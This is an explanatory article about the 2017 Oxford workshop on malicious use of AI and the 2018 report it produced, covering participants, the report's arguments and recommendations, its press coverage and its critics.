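# The 2017 Oxford workshop "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence" and the report it produced

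## Convening the workshop: who came and what they discussed

"Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence" was a workshop held in Oxford, England, on 19 and 20 February 2017. About three dozen people, most of them academics or employees of AI companies, met to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse artificial intelligence. Miles Brundage of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired the meeting. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) combines notes from the discussions with further research, and an appendix to the report gives the fullest public account of the meeting.

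### The organisers and their subject

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and Oxford closed it in 2024. In an update on its work in early 2017, the institute described research on humanity's long-run prospects, technical AI safety, the geopolitics and governance of AI, and dangerous pathogens (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). The Cambridge centre, which dates from 2012, studies risks that could end or cripple civilisation. A third organiser, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, is also based in Cambridge and opened in 2016 to study what AI might do to society.

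None of the three specialised in crime or policing. Much of the existing work on AI risk in their circles was about accidents. Brundage and colleagues use "AI safety" to mean making AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend, without unintended harm. They define malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. If a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because nobody thought to tell it that vases matter, that is an accident that better engineering would prevent. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot, which recognises a finance minister by sight and drives up to her. Making the robot more reliable would not protect her, because it is already doing what its owner wants.

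Avin (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a lecture at Cambridge, drew the same distinction in a grid, with "AI Safety" and "AI Security" each split into near term and long term. He recommended reading on accidents in both periods. He listed the new report for near-term misuse, but for long-term misuse he put a frowning face in place of any reading.

AI at the time of the workshop was weak by later standards. Over about five years, the best programs for labelling photographs had improved from roughly 70% correct to nearly 98%, against a human benchmark of 95%, and DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Text generation was less advanced. *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the ASU Origins Project's briefing papers for a workshop in Arizona that same month, predicted that by 2030 anyone could probably generate a four-paragraph email that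 read as if a close friend had written it. The transformer, the design on which later chatbots run, was published four months after the Oxford workshop.

By the time of the workshop, researchers had demonstrated a few attacks. The security company ZeroFox had built a program that wrote tweets to match a target's interests, each with a link that could have been malicious, and a large share of the targets clicked. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest in which programs attacked one another while defending themselves, though the winner did poorly afterwards against human experts. Even a year after the workshop, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented real attack that had used AI. The participants were basing their forecasts on experiments by researchers who meant no harm.

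### The two days

The first day, a Sunday, began with background talks by specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics, who concentrated on underexplored risks. In the afternoon the participants split into groups twice, first to discuss threats, by security domain and by scenario, and then to discuss possible defences. According to the event page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the organisers had asked them to consider automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the political problems of owning and regulating advanced AI.

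On the Monday, a smaller group met again to decide what to do next. They agreed that somebody should write a research agenda and, to give it a focus, voted on which preventive measures seemed useful and tractable. The appendix doesn't include the group's size, the options, or the vote count.

That vote deserves some caution. The whole group had spent one afternoon on both threats and defences, so the votes recorded informed hunches more than analysis. Tractability also depends on who is judging. Researchers and company staff probably find a measure more tractable when researchers and companies can carry it out, and nobody on the published list came from the governments that would have to pass laws or the police forces that would have to enforce them.

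### The guest list

The organisers published 36 names with each person's affiliation at the time. The breakdown below uses the first post listed for anyone with two.

| Affiliation in 2017 | Number | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 7 | Armstrong, Brundage, Cotton-Barratt, Drexler, Flynn, Garfinkel, Ord |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 3 | Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Tallinn |
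| Centre for Effective Altruism; Open Philanthropy Project | 3 | Askell, Page; Toner |
| AI companies and laboratories | 7 | Amodei, Clark (OpenAI); Krakovna, Laurie, Leike (DeepMind); Hofmann (Microsoft Research); Hwang (Google) |
| Other university posts | 12 | Anderson, Bryson, Crootof, Dafoe, Franke, Hadfield-Menell, Harknett, Ignatuschtschenko, Roff, Trask, Weng, Yampolskiy |
| Others | 4 | Collyer (Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction), Eckersley (Electronic Frontier Foundation), Scharre (Center for a New American Security), Shochat (Aleph, a venture capital firm) |

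The largest group of participants worked on AI or its long-term risks. A smaller but strong security group included Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor of security engineering; Ben Laurie, who had spent his career on cryptography and secure software; and Richard Harknett and Eva Ignatuschtschenko, who worked on cyber policy. Rebecca Crootof, Ulrike Franke, Heather Roff and Paul Scharre had all written on drones or autonomous weapons. Propaganda was on the agenda, but nobody on the participant list came from Facebook, Twitter, a newsroom or an election authority.

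Several participants became better known after the workshop. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive. Amanda Askell, then at a charity that promotes effective altruism (a movement for doing the most good per unit of money or effort), later led Anthropic's work on the character of its models. Jan Leike ran alignment research at OpenAI before he too moved to Anthropic. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board and in November 2023 was one of the directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Allan Dafoe set up the Centre for the Governance of AI and then went to DeepMind, and Brundage spent years leading policy research at OpenAI. These careers are poor evidence that the two-day workshop changed anything, because most of these people were already working on AI risk before February 2017, which is why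 they were invited.

No police force, intelligence service, ministry or regulator appears among the participants' affiliations. According to the event page, the organisers invited experts in counter-terrorism, law enforcement, cybersecurity, AI governance and AI safety. In the report, Brundage and colleagues list counter-terrorism among the fields represented, but not law enforcement. An academic with the right expertise may have attended in place of a practitioner, or the practitioners may have declined.

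Officials may also have attended without being listed, since the list appears to omit at least one participant. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's update, Sebastian Farquhar, a staff member there and later an author of the report, took part in the workshop, but his name is not among the 36. So probably no officials attended, but this is not certain.

### Views from the room

Brundage and colleagues attribute only a few opinions to the workshop, some worded more strongly than others. The rest of the report presents their own position, and they note that participants do not necessarily endorse all of it.

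One worry was that policymakers might not understand the technology well and so write bad rules, while researchers might avoid the subject of misuse for fear that discussing it would tarnish their field and bring funding cuts or premature regulation. Brundage and colleagues call these two factors self-reinforcing, presumably because rules get worse when the people who understand the systems stay away, and each bad rule gives researchers another reason to keep quiet. The fear of premature regulation was clearly a researcher's fear, and participants might have described the problem differently if more officials had attended.

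Participants were most positive about red teaming, and considered it "clearly valuable" to use it extensively in AI. The term comes from military practice and computer security, where experts deliberately attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses, sometimes against a "blue team" of defenders. Brundage and colleagues later argued for red teaming because most of the feared attacks were hypothetical, and an exercise would show how much skill an attack takes and whether a defence works. They left open whether such exercises could catch most serious flaws, or whether an AI system offers too many places to attack.

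Participants were much less enthusiastic about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. By 2017 it had worked for some quite complicated ordinary software, including seL4, the small core of an operating system. Participants' doubts did not extend to such conventional programs, but they expressed "substantial skepticism" about verifying AI systems because some were too complex. Brundage and colleagues added that a proof requires a precise statement of the desired behaviour, which is often hard to give in advance for AI. They still thought the question needed more analysis, and suggested that verifying parts of a system, especially its hardware, might be feasible where verifying the whole was not.

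The participants also explored what security features in AI hardware might be worth. Companies were increasingly training and running AI on specialised chips, and it is easier to build security into one type of chip, and to get people to use it, than to do so for computers in general. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a chip that would not let anyone copy a trained model off it unless the original was deleted first. Such chips would keep the number of copies of a dangerous system fixed, so somebody could in principle keep count. However, secure processors cost considerably more than ordinary ones, as the report notes, citing earlier work by Anderson, and a dishonest manufacturer could build in a weakness.

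Some attendees thought that concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. Ownership of advanced AI had been on the list of topics from the beginning, but the report classed concentration of power as a systemic threat and left it outside its scope, which was direct malicious use. The report's emphasis therefore doesn't reflect what these attendees feared most. Brundage and colleagues mention their view while discussing central access licensing, in which a provider lets customers use a capability through its own service, under terms and limits, without handing over the code or the model. This keeps the technology away from outside criminals, but it also concentrates it in a few organisations, where an insider or the organisation itself could misuse it.

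### What the format gained and cost

The organisers held the meeting under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it to a speaker or an institution. The rule is usually meant to encourage candour. Here, staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft could discuss how somebody might abuse their employers' technology without prompting news stories about their employers. The rule also protects the names of those present, so a guest could have asked to be left off the published list.

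People who were not at the workshop cannot tell whether "some attendees" means three people or fifteen. They also cannot tell whether the scepticism about formal verification came from the security engineers, who knew the method, or from people who had only heard of it. It would carry more weight if it came from the engineers.

Eleven of the 36 people on the guest list had a post at one of the two institutes whose staff chaired the meeting, counting Leike, who divided his time between DeepMind and Oxford. Toner's employer, Open Philanthropy, was a major funder of the Future of Humanity Institute, which reported a new grant of roughly £1.7 million that quarter. Many of the others had met very recently. Toby Ord and Eric Drexler had attended a conference at Asilomar, California, in January. The conference programme, the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), lists Dafoe and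 Owen Cotton-Barratt on a panel moderated by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Cambridge centre.

People who know each other need less time for introductions and definitions, which was useful with only one afternoon for discussion. They also tend to share blind spots. A fraud investigator could have told the room which scams make money and which are too much trouble, and a dissident could have described what surveillance already did without AI. Brundage and colleagues seem to have recognized that such perspectives were missing, since one of their four main recommendations is to bring a wider range of people into the discussion, including national security experts, civil society and the general public.

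### The exercise in Arizona

Four days after the Oxford meeting ended, some of the same people took part in a red-team exercise. Arizona State University, where Brundage also had an affiliation, brought together about 40 scientists, security specialists and policy experts from 24 to 26 February, with money from Elon Musk and Tallinn. According to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral reprinted, participants submitted worst-case scenarios beforehand, set five to 25 years in the future and based on technology that existed or looked possible. Red teams then played the attackers in the chosen scenarios, and blue teams tried to stop them. The programme of the ASU Origins Project lists Brundage on two red teams, one manipulating financial markets and the other spreading propaganda in a democracy, and Avin as chair of the propaganda session. Amodei, Tallinn and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge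 centre also attended.

This meeting did include a government official, John Launchbury, who directed one of DARPA's offices and talked to the press. He took part in a session about a cyberweapon that hides itself and resists every attempt to remove it. The defenders argued that such an attack would need so much computing power and communication that somebody would notice. The attackers replied that they could hide the activity behind something harmless, such as an addictive video game that innocent people would play for them. Launchbury said the defenders did not do well.

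## Writing the report: from workshop notes to recommendations

Shortly after the workshop, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said a research agenda would follow "over the coming months". On 20 February 2018, a year to the day after the workshop ended, Brundage, Avin and 24 co-authors published a report of about 100 pages. The agenda takes up less than a third of the report, and much of the rest describes threats.

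### A year of drafting

Brundage and colleagues added research to the workshop notes, some of which predated the workshop. They sent a draft to everyone who had attended and to other experts. In his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) calls Avin his "primary collaborator" on both the workshop and the report. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), the work took almost a year.

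Avin was presenting the findings in public well before the report was finished. *Shahar Avin: Near-term AI security risks* (EA Global, 2017), a page dated 3 November, describes his talk as coming "just before a big report comes out". The report came out three and a half months later. In the meantime "deepfakes", pornographic videos with another person's face swapped in, spread on Reddit, and the authors added a passage about them. They thought that the site's crackdown had probably slowed the spread somewhat, at least among less skilled users. An appendix still dates the Arizona red-team exercise to "earlier this year", although the exercise was a year old by publication.

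Sixteen of the 26 authors appear on the published list of participants. The other ten are Thomas Zeitzoff of American University, Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame, Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield of the Cambridge centre, and Sebastian Farquhar, Clare Lyle and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute. Farquhar seems to have attended without being listed, so probably 17 authors attended.

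Some of the newcomers brought knowledge that the workshop had lacked. Zeitzoff studies social media, and American University's *Report Raises Risks of Artificial Intelligence Playing Out in Political Reality* credits him with helping on the politics section. Filar and Hyrum Anderson had taken part in experiments on whether AI could learn to evade security software, which the report uses as evidence. Ross Anderson, Laurie, Harknett and Ignatuschtschenko, who had supplied much of the workshop's security expertise, did not become authors, though the acknowledgements thank Ross Anderson. Of the four AI companies at the workshop, only OpenAI had staff among the authors. Eleven of the 26 authors worked at the two institutes that had chaired the workshop, a larger share than among the participants.

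The authors list themselves in order of contribution, with Amodei last. They acknowledge "many disagreements" among themselves, many of which they expected to last until real attacks and defences provided more data. Because they don't say what they disagreed about, and the workshop participants weren't bound to the findings, readers can't tell how many people supported any particular claim.

### What the authors left out

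Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that might plausibly exist within five years. This kept them close to systems that somebody could examine, and readers could soon check their forecasts. But a treaty or a new type of secure chip can easily take more than five years, so work on later dangers has to begin while they are still outside the limit. The writers did not keep to it strictly. They look more than five years ahead in their chapter on attack and defence, and they warn in their conclusion of powerful systems to which somebody could "just add your own goals".

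They also limited the report to deliberate harm, filling a gap left by earlier work on the social effects of AI, which had paid more attention to unintended harms such as algorithmic bias. But intent is hard to judge when the attacker is a government. In one of the fictional scenarios, a man called Avinash posts angry rants about corruption and orders smoke bombs for a protest, and the police arrest him because a prediction system has flagged him as a threat. The officers presumably think they are preventing violence. Brundage and colleagues judge harm from the victim's point of view, so the report includes such cases. This approach also means that people who disagree about the police will disagree about whether the system is malicious.

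The report's most consequential omission is systemic threats. It does not cover mass unemployment, developers who neglect safety because they are racing one another, or wars that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast. The report calls these threats "real, important, and urgent", but each could fill its own report, and a group that tried to cover them all in a year would probably have said little about any.

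The same decision excluded the concentration of power that some attendees feared most, and this exclusion affected the report's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues discuss several defences that depend on large technology companies, which can protect millions of customers at once. They acknowledge that this would concentrate data and power further, but because that risk was outside the report's scope, they did not have to weigh it against the benefit. In a lecture nine days after publication, Avin listed "power distribution" and "race dynamics" as long-term risks of malicious use, so at least one of the two lead authors did not regard them as separate from the report's subject.

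### Six properties and three changes

The report's central argument starts from six properties of AI that matter for security. The table gives each property's main effect and an example based on the report.

| Property | Example | Effect on threats |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | A drone that delivers parcels may differ little from one that delivers explosives | Researchers cannot easily avoid producing something harmful |
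| Efficient and scalable | One face-recognition system can watch many cameras for less than human analysts would cost | More attacks on more targets |
| Able to exceed human ability | Software learns to imitate a particular person's voice | New kinds of attack |
| Increases anonymity and psychological distance | An assassin with an autonomous weapon need not be present or see the victim | More willing attackers, who are harder to identify |
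| Spreads quickly | Other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks | More people able to attack |
| Has unsolved weaknesses | Small changes to an image of a stop sign can make a self-driving car misread it | Attacks on AI systems themselves |

Brundage and colleagues inferred from these that threats would change in three ways unless someone developed adequate defences first. Existing threats would expand, because cheap and widely available tools would let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more victims. New threats would appear, either because AI could do things no human team could, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, or because defenders would come to rely on AI systems that attackers could fool. If one system controlled many robots, a single attack could make them all fail together. Finally, the typical attack would become more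 effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI.

The argument from cost is the strongest here, because it assumes only that criminals respond to prices. The argument from psychological distance is weaker. Brundage and colleagues point out that military drone operators, who are far from their targets but have to watch them, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. They infer that attackers could become much more willing to attack if a weapon spared them from watching. That may be true of some killers, but the argument doesn't apply to people who commit fraud by email, because they already never see their victims.

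The report then applies the framework to digital, physical and political security, where defenders are in quite different positions. In digital security, one company's spam filter can protect a vast number of people, and it improves as more of them use it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which co-released the report, was particularly worried that ordinary computers were too insecure to be a good platform for high-stakes AI.

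Physical attacks can happen anywhere, but nets, lasers and radar are expensive, so they are used at airports rather than on crowded streets. Brundage and colleagues saw more hope in the supply chain. DJI alone had about 70% of the consumer drone market, so security standards for a few such manufacturers would cover most drones on sale.

Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and forged recordings. The authors thought the technology for recording and authenticating events was still ahead of forgery at the time, but they expected convincing fakes to weaken video as evidence and to help guilty people deny real footage. Most of their countermeasures are meant to protect public debate in democracies. They offer much less to people under authoritarian rule, where the government that would have to adopt a safeguard is also the attacker.

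### The arithmetic of spear phishing

Spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages tailored to one target, is the report's main example of an expanding threat. It succeeds more often than generic phishing, but somebody has to pick each target, research them and write a plausible message. Attackers therefore have to choose between reaching many people and fooling a large share of a few. Brundage and colleagues cite Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) on this trade-off. Herley asked why so many people neglect basic precautions online and come to no harm. His explanation was that an attack requiring effort for each victim is profitable only against people with unusually valuable assets, which most people don't have.

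A target is worth attacking when *p* × *G* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain from a success and *C* is the cost of an attempt. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a tailored message succeeds 5% of the time and a population of one million falls into three groups.

| People | Gain from a success | Expected gain per attempt | Profit per attempt at a cost of $100 | Profit per attempt at a cost of $1 |
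|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $900 | $999 |
| 99,000 | $1,000 | $50 | −$50 | $49 |
| 900,000 | $100 | $5 | −$95 | $4 |

When the labour for each message costs $100, only the richest 1,000 people are worth attacking, and the attacker makes $900,000 from them. If AI cuts the cost to $1, everyone is worth attacking. The total profit rises to $9.45 million, about nine-tenths of it from people who were not worth attacking before. The smallest gain that justifies an attempt, *C* divided by *p*, falls from $2,000 to $20.

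Defences can change the values in the same formula. Suppose better filters and warnings reduce the success rate from 5% to 0.5%. The expected gain from each of the 900,000 poorest people drops to 50 cents, so it is no longer worth sending them a $1 message, but it is still worth sending one to each of the other 100,000.

Making messages cheaper also leaves the criminal's other costs in place. Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, emphasises the difficulty of turning stolen access into money, partly because banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. If collecting the money costs $90 per successful fraud, a $100 gain shrinks to $10, and the poorest group again becomes unprofitable. Brundage and colleagues mention that criminals might automate payment processing, but they do not consider the difficulty of collecting the money when they discuss spear phishing.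 Their prediction that more people would become targets follows fairly directly from lower costs, but how many more depends on costs that message-writing software does not affect.

### Recommendations

The report makes four short, general recommendations. The first two respond to participants' worry about ill-informed rules and researchers staying silent. The first is that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and should not impede research unless the benefits justify it. The second is that researchers should let possible misuse influence what they work on, and should contact the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application. The third is that the AI field should borrow methods from disciplines with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. The fourth is to involve a wider range of people. OpenAI cut the list to three points in its own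 summary and dropped the recommendation to policymakers, though it did advise researchers to talk to them.

Brundage and colleagues set out four areas for research, mostly as questions, and none of the recommendations specifies an agency, a budget or a deadline. They explain that the work was exploratory, and that they wanted to identify ideas worth investigating before anybody made detailed proposals that might not be viable.

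One area is cooperation with the cybersecurity community, including red teaming, formal verification and the confidential reporting of flaws. Somebody who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the developer first and allows time for a fix before publishing it. Brundage and colleagues ask whether AI should have a similar practice, and what would count as a fix, since a developer may not be able to correct a trained model as neatly as a line of code.

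Another area is a culture of responsibility, which includes ethics teaching, professional standards and protection for whistleblowers. The authors acknowledge that nobody had studied how ethics courses affect AI researchers' decisions in the long term. They include privacy tools among the technological and policy solutions because tailored fraud and propaganda depend on personal data. Some existing methods allowed several parties to compute a result without revealing their data to one another, but these methods could increase the amount of computation by several orders of magnitude. The authors also ask whether anyone could monitor the world's computing hardware, and whether laws against hacking cover a person who deceives an AI system with doctored data.

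### How much to publish

The remaining research area was openness. AI researchers generally put their papers online, often with source code, which helped others check and build on their work. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should publish some results later, in less detail or not at all.

Their first proposal was pre-publication risk assessment. Before releasing a result, researchers would consider what could happen if the capability became widely available, then decide how much to publish. They could describe the achievement vaguely, outline the algorithm, or release the code and the trained model with a tutorial. Each further step reduces the skill that another person needs to reproduce the capability. That applies to criminals and honest researchers alike, so holding back details also slows science and legitimate products. The report gives software that imitates a chosen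 person's voice as an example of a result that might be too risky to publish in full, though it says openness would still have some value for people who test security.

The idea of holding back AI results came partly from computer security, where researchers often publish a demonstration that a flaw exists without a fully working attack. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes a possible institution that would hold back a result until safeguards were ready, while its discoverers kept the credit. The comparison with computer security is imperfect. A delay gives a software maker time to fix a flaw, but human hearing can't be fixed to detect imitated voices. Delaying the release of voice imitation therefore helps only if banks, broadcasters and others use the time to stop relying on voices as proof of identity.

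Brundage and colleagues asked whether such assessments would be premature while few critical systems used AI, and whether anyone could predict confidently which capabilities people would abuse. They warned that companies might cite misuse when they really wanted to keep a commercial advantage, and wanted anyone who restricted publication to explain why publicly. They also thought restrictions on code alone were unlikely to succeed fully, because compliance would be incomplete and well-funded attackers could steal the code, which would mean that secrecy mainly hinders less capable attackers.

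The second proposal was central access licensing, in which customers use a model only through its provider's service. Some companies already sold image recognition this way. The provider can forbid malicious use in its terms, which gives it grounds for legal action, and can limit how fast anybody uses the service. It could also make bulk use expensive. In the invented example above, a charge of $5 per message would raise the attacker's cost to $6 and make the poorest 900,000 people unprofitable to target again, though honest customers would have to pay the charge too. Charging for bulk use resembles an old proposal to require a little computing time for every email sent, and the report cites a critique of that approach by Laurie, one of the workshop's participants, and Richard Clayton.

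Central access has other weaknesses. It shuts out well-intentioned researchers who need to study the model itself. A determined customer may be able to reconstruct much of a model from its answers. A provider may not be able to tell a fraudster's request from a salesman's. Central access also works only while outsiders cannot build an equivalent model, and Brundage and colleagues asked how long that would last as computing power became cheaper.

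A third possibility was to share hazardous results only within a trusted group, whose members might agree to random inspections. The authors recommended none of these schemes outright. Brundage later argued in his dissertation that the difficulty of publishing general-purpose AI systems responsibly had been neglected. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) argued more firmly for restrictions on particular capabilities, including limits on who may use them.

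### Attack and defence

Brundage and colleagues expected attempts at misuse to increase as AI spread, just as criminals had started using electricity and computer networks once these were easier to use than to avoid. They did not predict whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, but thought any balance between them would probably be short-lived.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was fairly optimistic about defences that are visible, need little new coordination and serve the interests of those who must provide them. For instance, a large email company wants its customers to receive less fraud and can improve its filter without asking anyone. Governments and major corporations have the most to lose and can pay for protection early. The report concluded that the most destructive attacks, such as one on a facility holding weapons of mass destruction,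 were the least likely.

Small businesses, poorer states and private individuals were in a worse position and would depend on protection that was built into ordinary products or cost very little. Companies might also have too little incentive to protect their customers' data, because the customers suffer when it is lost, even though only the company could have secured it. Brundage and colleagues thought that regulation might be needed in such cases. Otherwise, they feared a steady run of small and medium-sized attacks by people who were hard to identify or punish, and a gradual loss of trust within and between societies.

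*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that manipulation would be much harder to defend against than attacks on computers, because people learn slowly and forget, whereas a company can send a corrected program to millions of machines overnight. It noted that even cybersecurity experts can fall for a well-targeted email.

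## Publishing the report: press, critics and governments

The organisations behind the report announced it in different tones. The EFF began with the good it expected AI to do in health, transport and city planning before turning to the risks. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei wrote in OpenAI's post that they were "excited to start having this discussion" with other researchers, policymakers and the public. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, was more dramatic and described the report as a "clarion call" about a "clear and present danger".

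Several journalists borrowed from the Cambridge version, which differed from the report in important ways, including the period covered. The report covered only the next five years, while the university wrote of "the next decade". The longer period came partly from inside the project, since the university quoted one of the report's authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as saying that they had imagined the world in "the next five to ten years".

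The university also softened a recommendation in its press release. Brundage and colleagues wanted the possibility of misuse to influence what researchers chose to work on. The university wrote only that researchers should be "mindful of and proactive about" misuse, which they could do without changing their plans.

Under its headline, the university quoted the first half of a remark by Brundage, about "superhuman hacking, surveillance, persuasion, and physical target identification". In the full quotation, further down the page, Brundage also mentioned abilities that are "subhuman" but far more scalable than human labour. The second half is closer to the report's main argument, which is about cost.

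### Four short stories

The report gave journalists plenty of material. One chapter lists possible attacks and illustrates them with four pieces of fiction. In one, a woman called Jackie manages a security robot whose manufacturer guarantees that nobody can hack it. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains, and criminals send her an infected brochure about them, which steals her password for the robot. In another, a gang uses AI to find software flaws and releases ransomware called WannaLaugh. Tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each to get their data back, and the countermeasures that stop it wreck millions more devices. A third story, about political security, follows Avinash, whom the police arrest after a prediction system flags him.

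Commentators were particularly drawn to the story of the cleaning robot, which is written as an interim report on the murder of a fictional German finance minister. The robot enters the ministry's underground car park late at night, waits for two of the ministry's own robots of the same brand, and follows them into a lift. On the day of the attack it picks up litter and sweeps corridors until it sees the minister. Then it drives up to her and a bomb inside it explodes. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where somebody bought it with cash. Shops around Berlin sell several hundred of that make every week, and the investigators have no other leads.

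Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts". Some might not be technically possible within five years, or might be possible but never happen. They added that a few were already happening on a small scale.

The killer in the report's story buys the cleaning robot, but some retellings changed this detail. Even OpenAI, whose staff had helped to write the report, described attackers "hacking a cleaning robot" in its post, and Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018) mentions the "hijacking" of cleaning robots. If attackers had hijacked one of the ministry's robots, the manufacturer could have prevented the murder with better security. Stopping a killer who owns the robot would instead require controls on sales or checks on what enters the building. In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, an article for the Future of Life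 Institute, Cussins (2018) read the story more carefully and suggested that it might justify a register of robots. A register could have helped the police identify the owner, although a careful assassin would presumably have stolen a robot or registered it under a false name.

OpenAI's post also attributes the surveillance in the Avinash story to "rogue states". The original story names no country, and Avinash criticises his government freely until the software flags him. Readers could equally take it as a warning about a democracy, but OpenAI's version excludes that reading.

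### How the message changed

Vice reported that "26 leading AI researchers met in Oxford" to discuss the malicious use of "superhuman artificial intelligence". The report had 26 authors, but more people attended the workshop. The word "superhuman" was also misleading, since the report covers systems that beat people at particular tasks, along with many that don't, and largely excludes machines that surpass people at everything. Vice was otherwise more careful than most outlets. It quoted the recommendation to researchers in full and ended with the authors' admission that they disagreed among themselves.

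Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* listed five main recommendations, but the report has four. The extra one was to develop "normative and ethical frameworks", whereas the report lists ethical standards among the subjects for further research. Gizmodo also gave the period covered as five to ten years, as did Hood (2018) in *Top experts warn against 'malicious use' of AI*, written for the news agency AFP. DW's *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018) kept the five-year limit but counted 25 authors. It also said they had recommended regulating AI as a dual-use military and commercial technology. The authors called AI dual-use and asked what regulation might achieve, but none of their four recommendations calls for such regulation.

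The BBC article *AI ripe for exploitation, experts warn* (Wakefield, 2018) reported the five-year limit correctly but introduced Avin's examples as cases in which AI could turn "rogue". In every example a person was to blame, such as a hacker searching for flaws in code or someone who buys a drone and trains it to recognise a victim's face.

The wrong head counts did little harm. Doubling the forecast period from five years to ten did more, because it made the forecasts harder to check. The five years after publication ended in February 2023, but a reader who had heard "ten" would have to wait until 2028 before calling any of them wrong. The word "rogue" probably did the most harm, because it made a report about crime and state power sound like one about disobedient machines.

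Silicon Republic treated the possible loss of human control in warfare as a "worrying prediction". The authors are partly responsible for this kind of reading, because they put the word "Forecasting" in their subtitle. Their warning about definitive forecasts is one sentence in a chapter introduction, while the stories are the most memorable part of the report.

### Critics

Five days after publication, the writer Kenan Malik argued in his *Observer* column, *The need for an intelligent debate about artificial intelligence* (Malik, 2018), that people should worry more about panic over technology than about robots. He preferred the report to the apocalyptic warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk because it dealt with real technology and showed AI making existing problems worse. But he thought it looked for the causes of those problems in the wrong place.

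He thought the cleaning-robot story showed a failure of ordinary security, because if nobody checks a ministry for explosives, a person can carry in a bomb as easily as a robot can. He is right that a search at the door would stop both. But a person who carries in a bomb is likely to die or be caught, which deters most people. Brundage and colleagues argued that a machine removes this deterrent, so more people might be willing to try.

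Malik also pointed out that governments had spent two decades worrying about terrorists with "dirty bombs" while actual terrorists drove cars into crowds. The report partly answers this with the example of Islamic State, which had recently used cheap hobby drones to attack from the air, something armed groups without an air force could not do before. A drone from a shop is closer to a car than to a dirty bomb. Terrorists who prefer simple methods may well use advanced technology once it is cheap and easy to use, but the example doesn't show that they will prefer it to a car.

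Discussing faked videos, Malik argued that people had lived with Photoshop for 30 years and had learned to distrust pictures. He thought fake news spreads because society has fragmented and people accept whatever fits their beliefs. His argument is good for political propaganda, where the audience often wants to believe, but much weaker for fraud. Brundage and colleagues noted that most people can't convincingly imitate another person's voice. The public has therefore had little reason to learn to distrust a familiar voice on the telephone.

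Malik's last objection was to the remedies. He feared that people would accept more state surveillance to keep AI safe, and would let a select few individuals and institutions keep certain research to themselves. Brundage and colleagues shared the first fear, and listed the use of automated surveillance to suppress dissent first among political threats. As for the second, they had only asked whether restrictions might work, and thought that limiting the spread of a development would probably be difficult. But they had left concentration of power outside the report's scope, so they had no full answer to someone who thought it the greater danger.

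Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the web security company High-Tech Bridge, told Gizmodo that the authors were overstating the risks. He said criminals already used simple machine learning, but they succeeded because of basic security failures, and AI was only an "auxiliary accelerator". He expected no substantial new risk in the digital world for at least five years, partly because developing AI required long, expensive investments that criminals could not afford.

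The authors accepted the point about basic failures. Peter Eckersley of the EFF, a co-author, told E-Commerce Times that AI could make cybersecurity better or worse, and called for "massive new investments in computer security". Kolochenko's argument about cost is less convincing, because criminals can copy methods from published research instead of developing their own. His word "accelerator" doesn't really contradict the report either, since the report's main prediction about crime was that familiar attacks would become cheaper and more frequent.

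The day after publication, a critic made a more technical complaint in the blog post *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), objecting that Brundage and colleagues called many things "plausible" without giving probabilities or defining the word. Security professionals usually calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the damage it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would cost $1 billion, while another is certain to happen and would cost $50 million. The expected losses are $1 million and $50 million a year, so the smaller attack deserves far more attention. Without probabilities, a reader can't tell which of the four stories are like the first attack and which are like the second.

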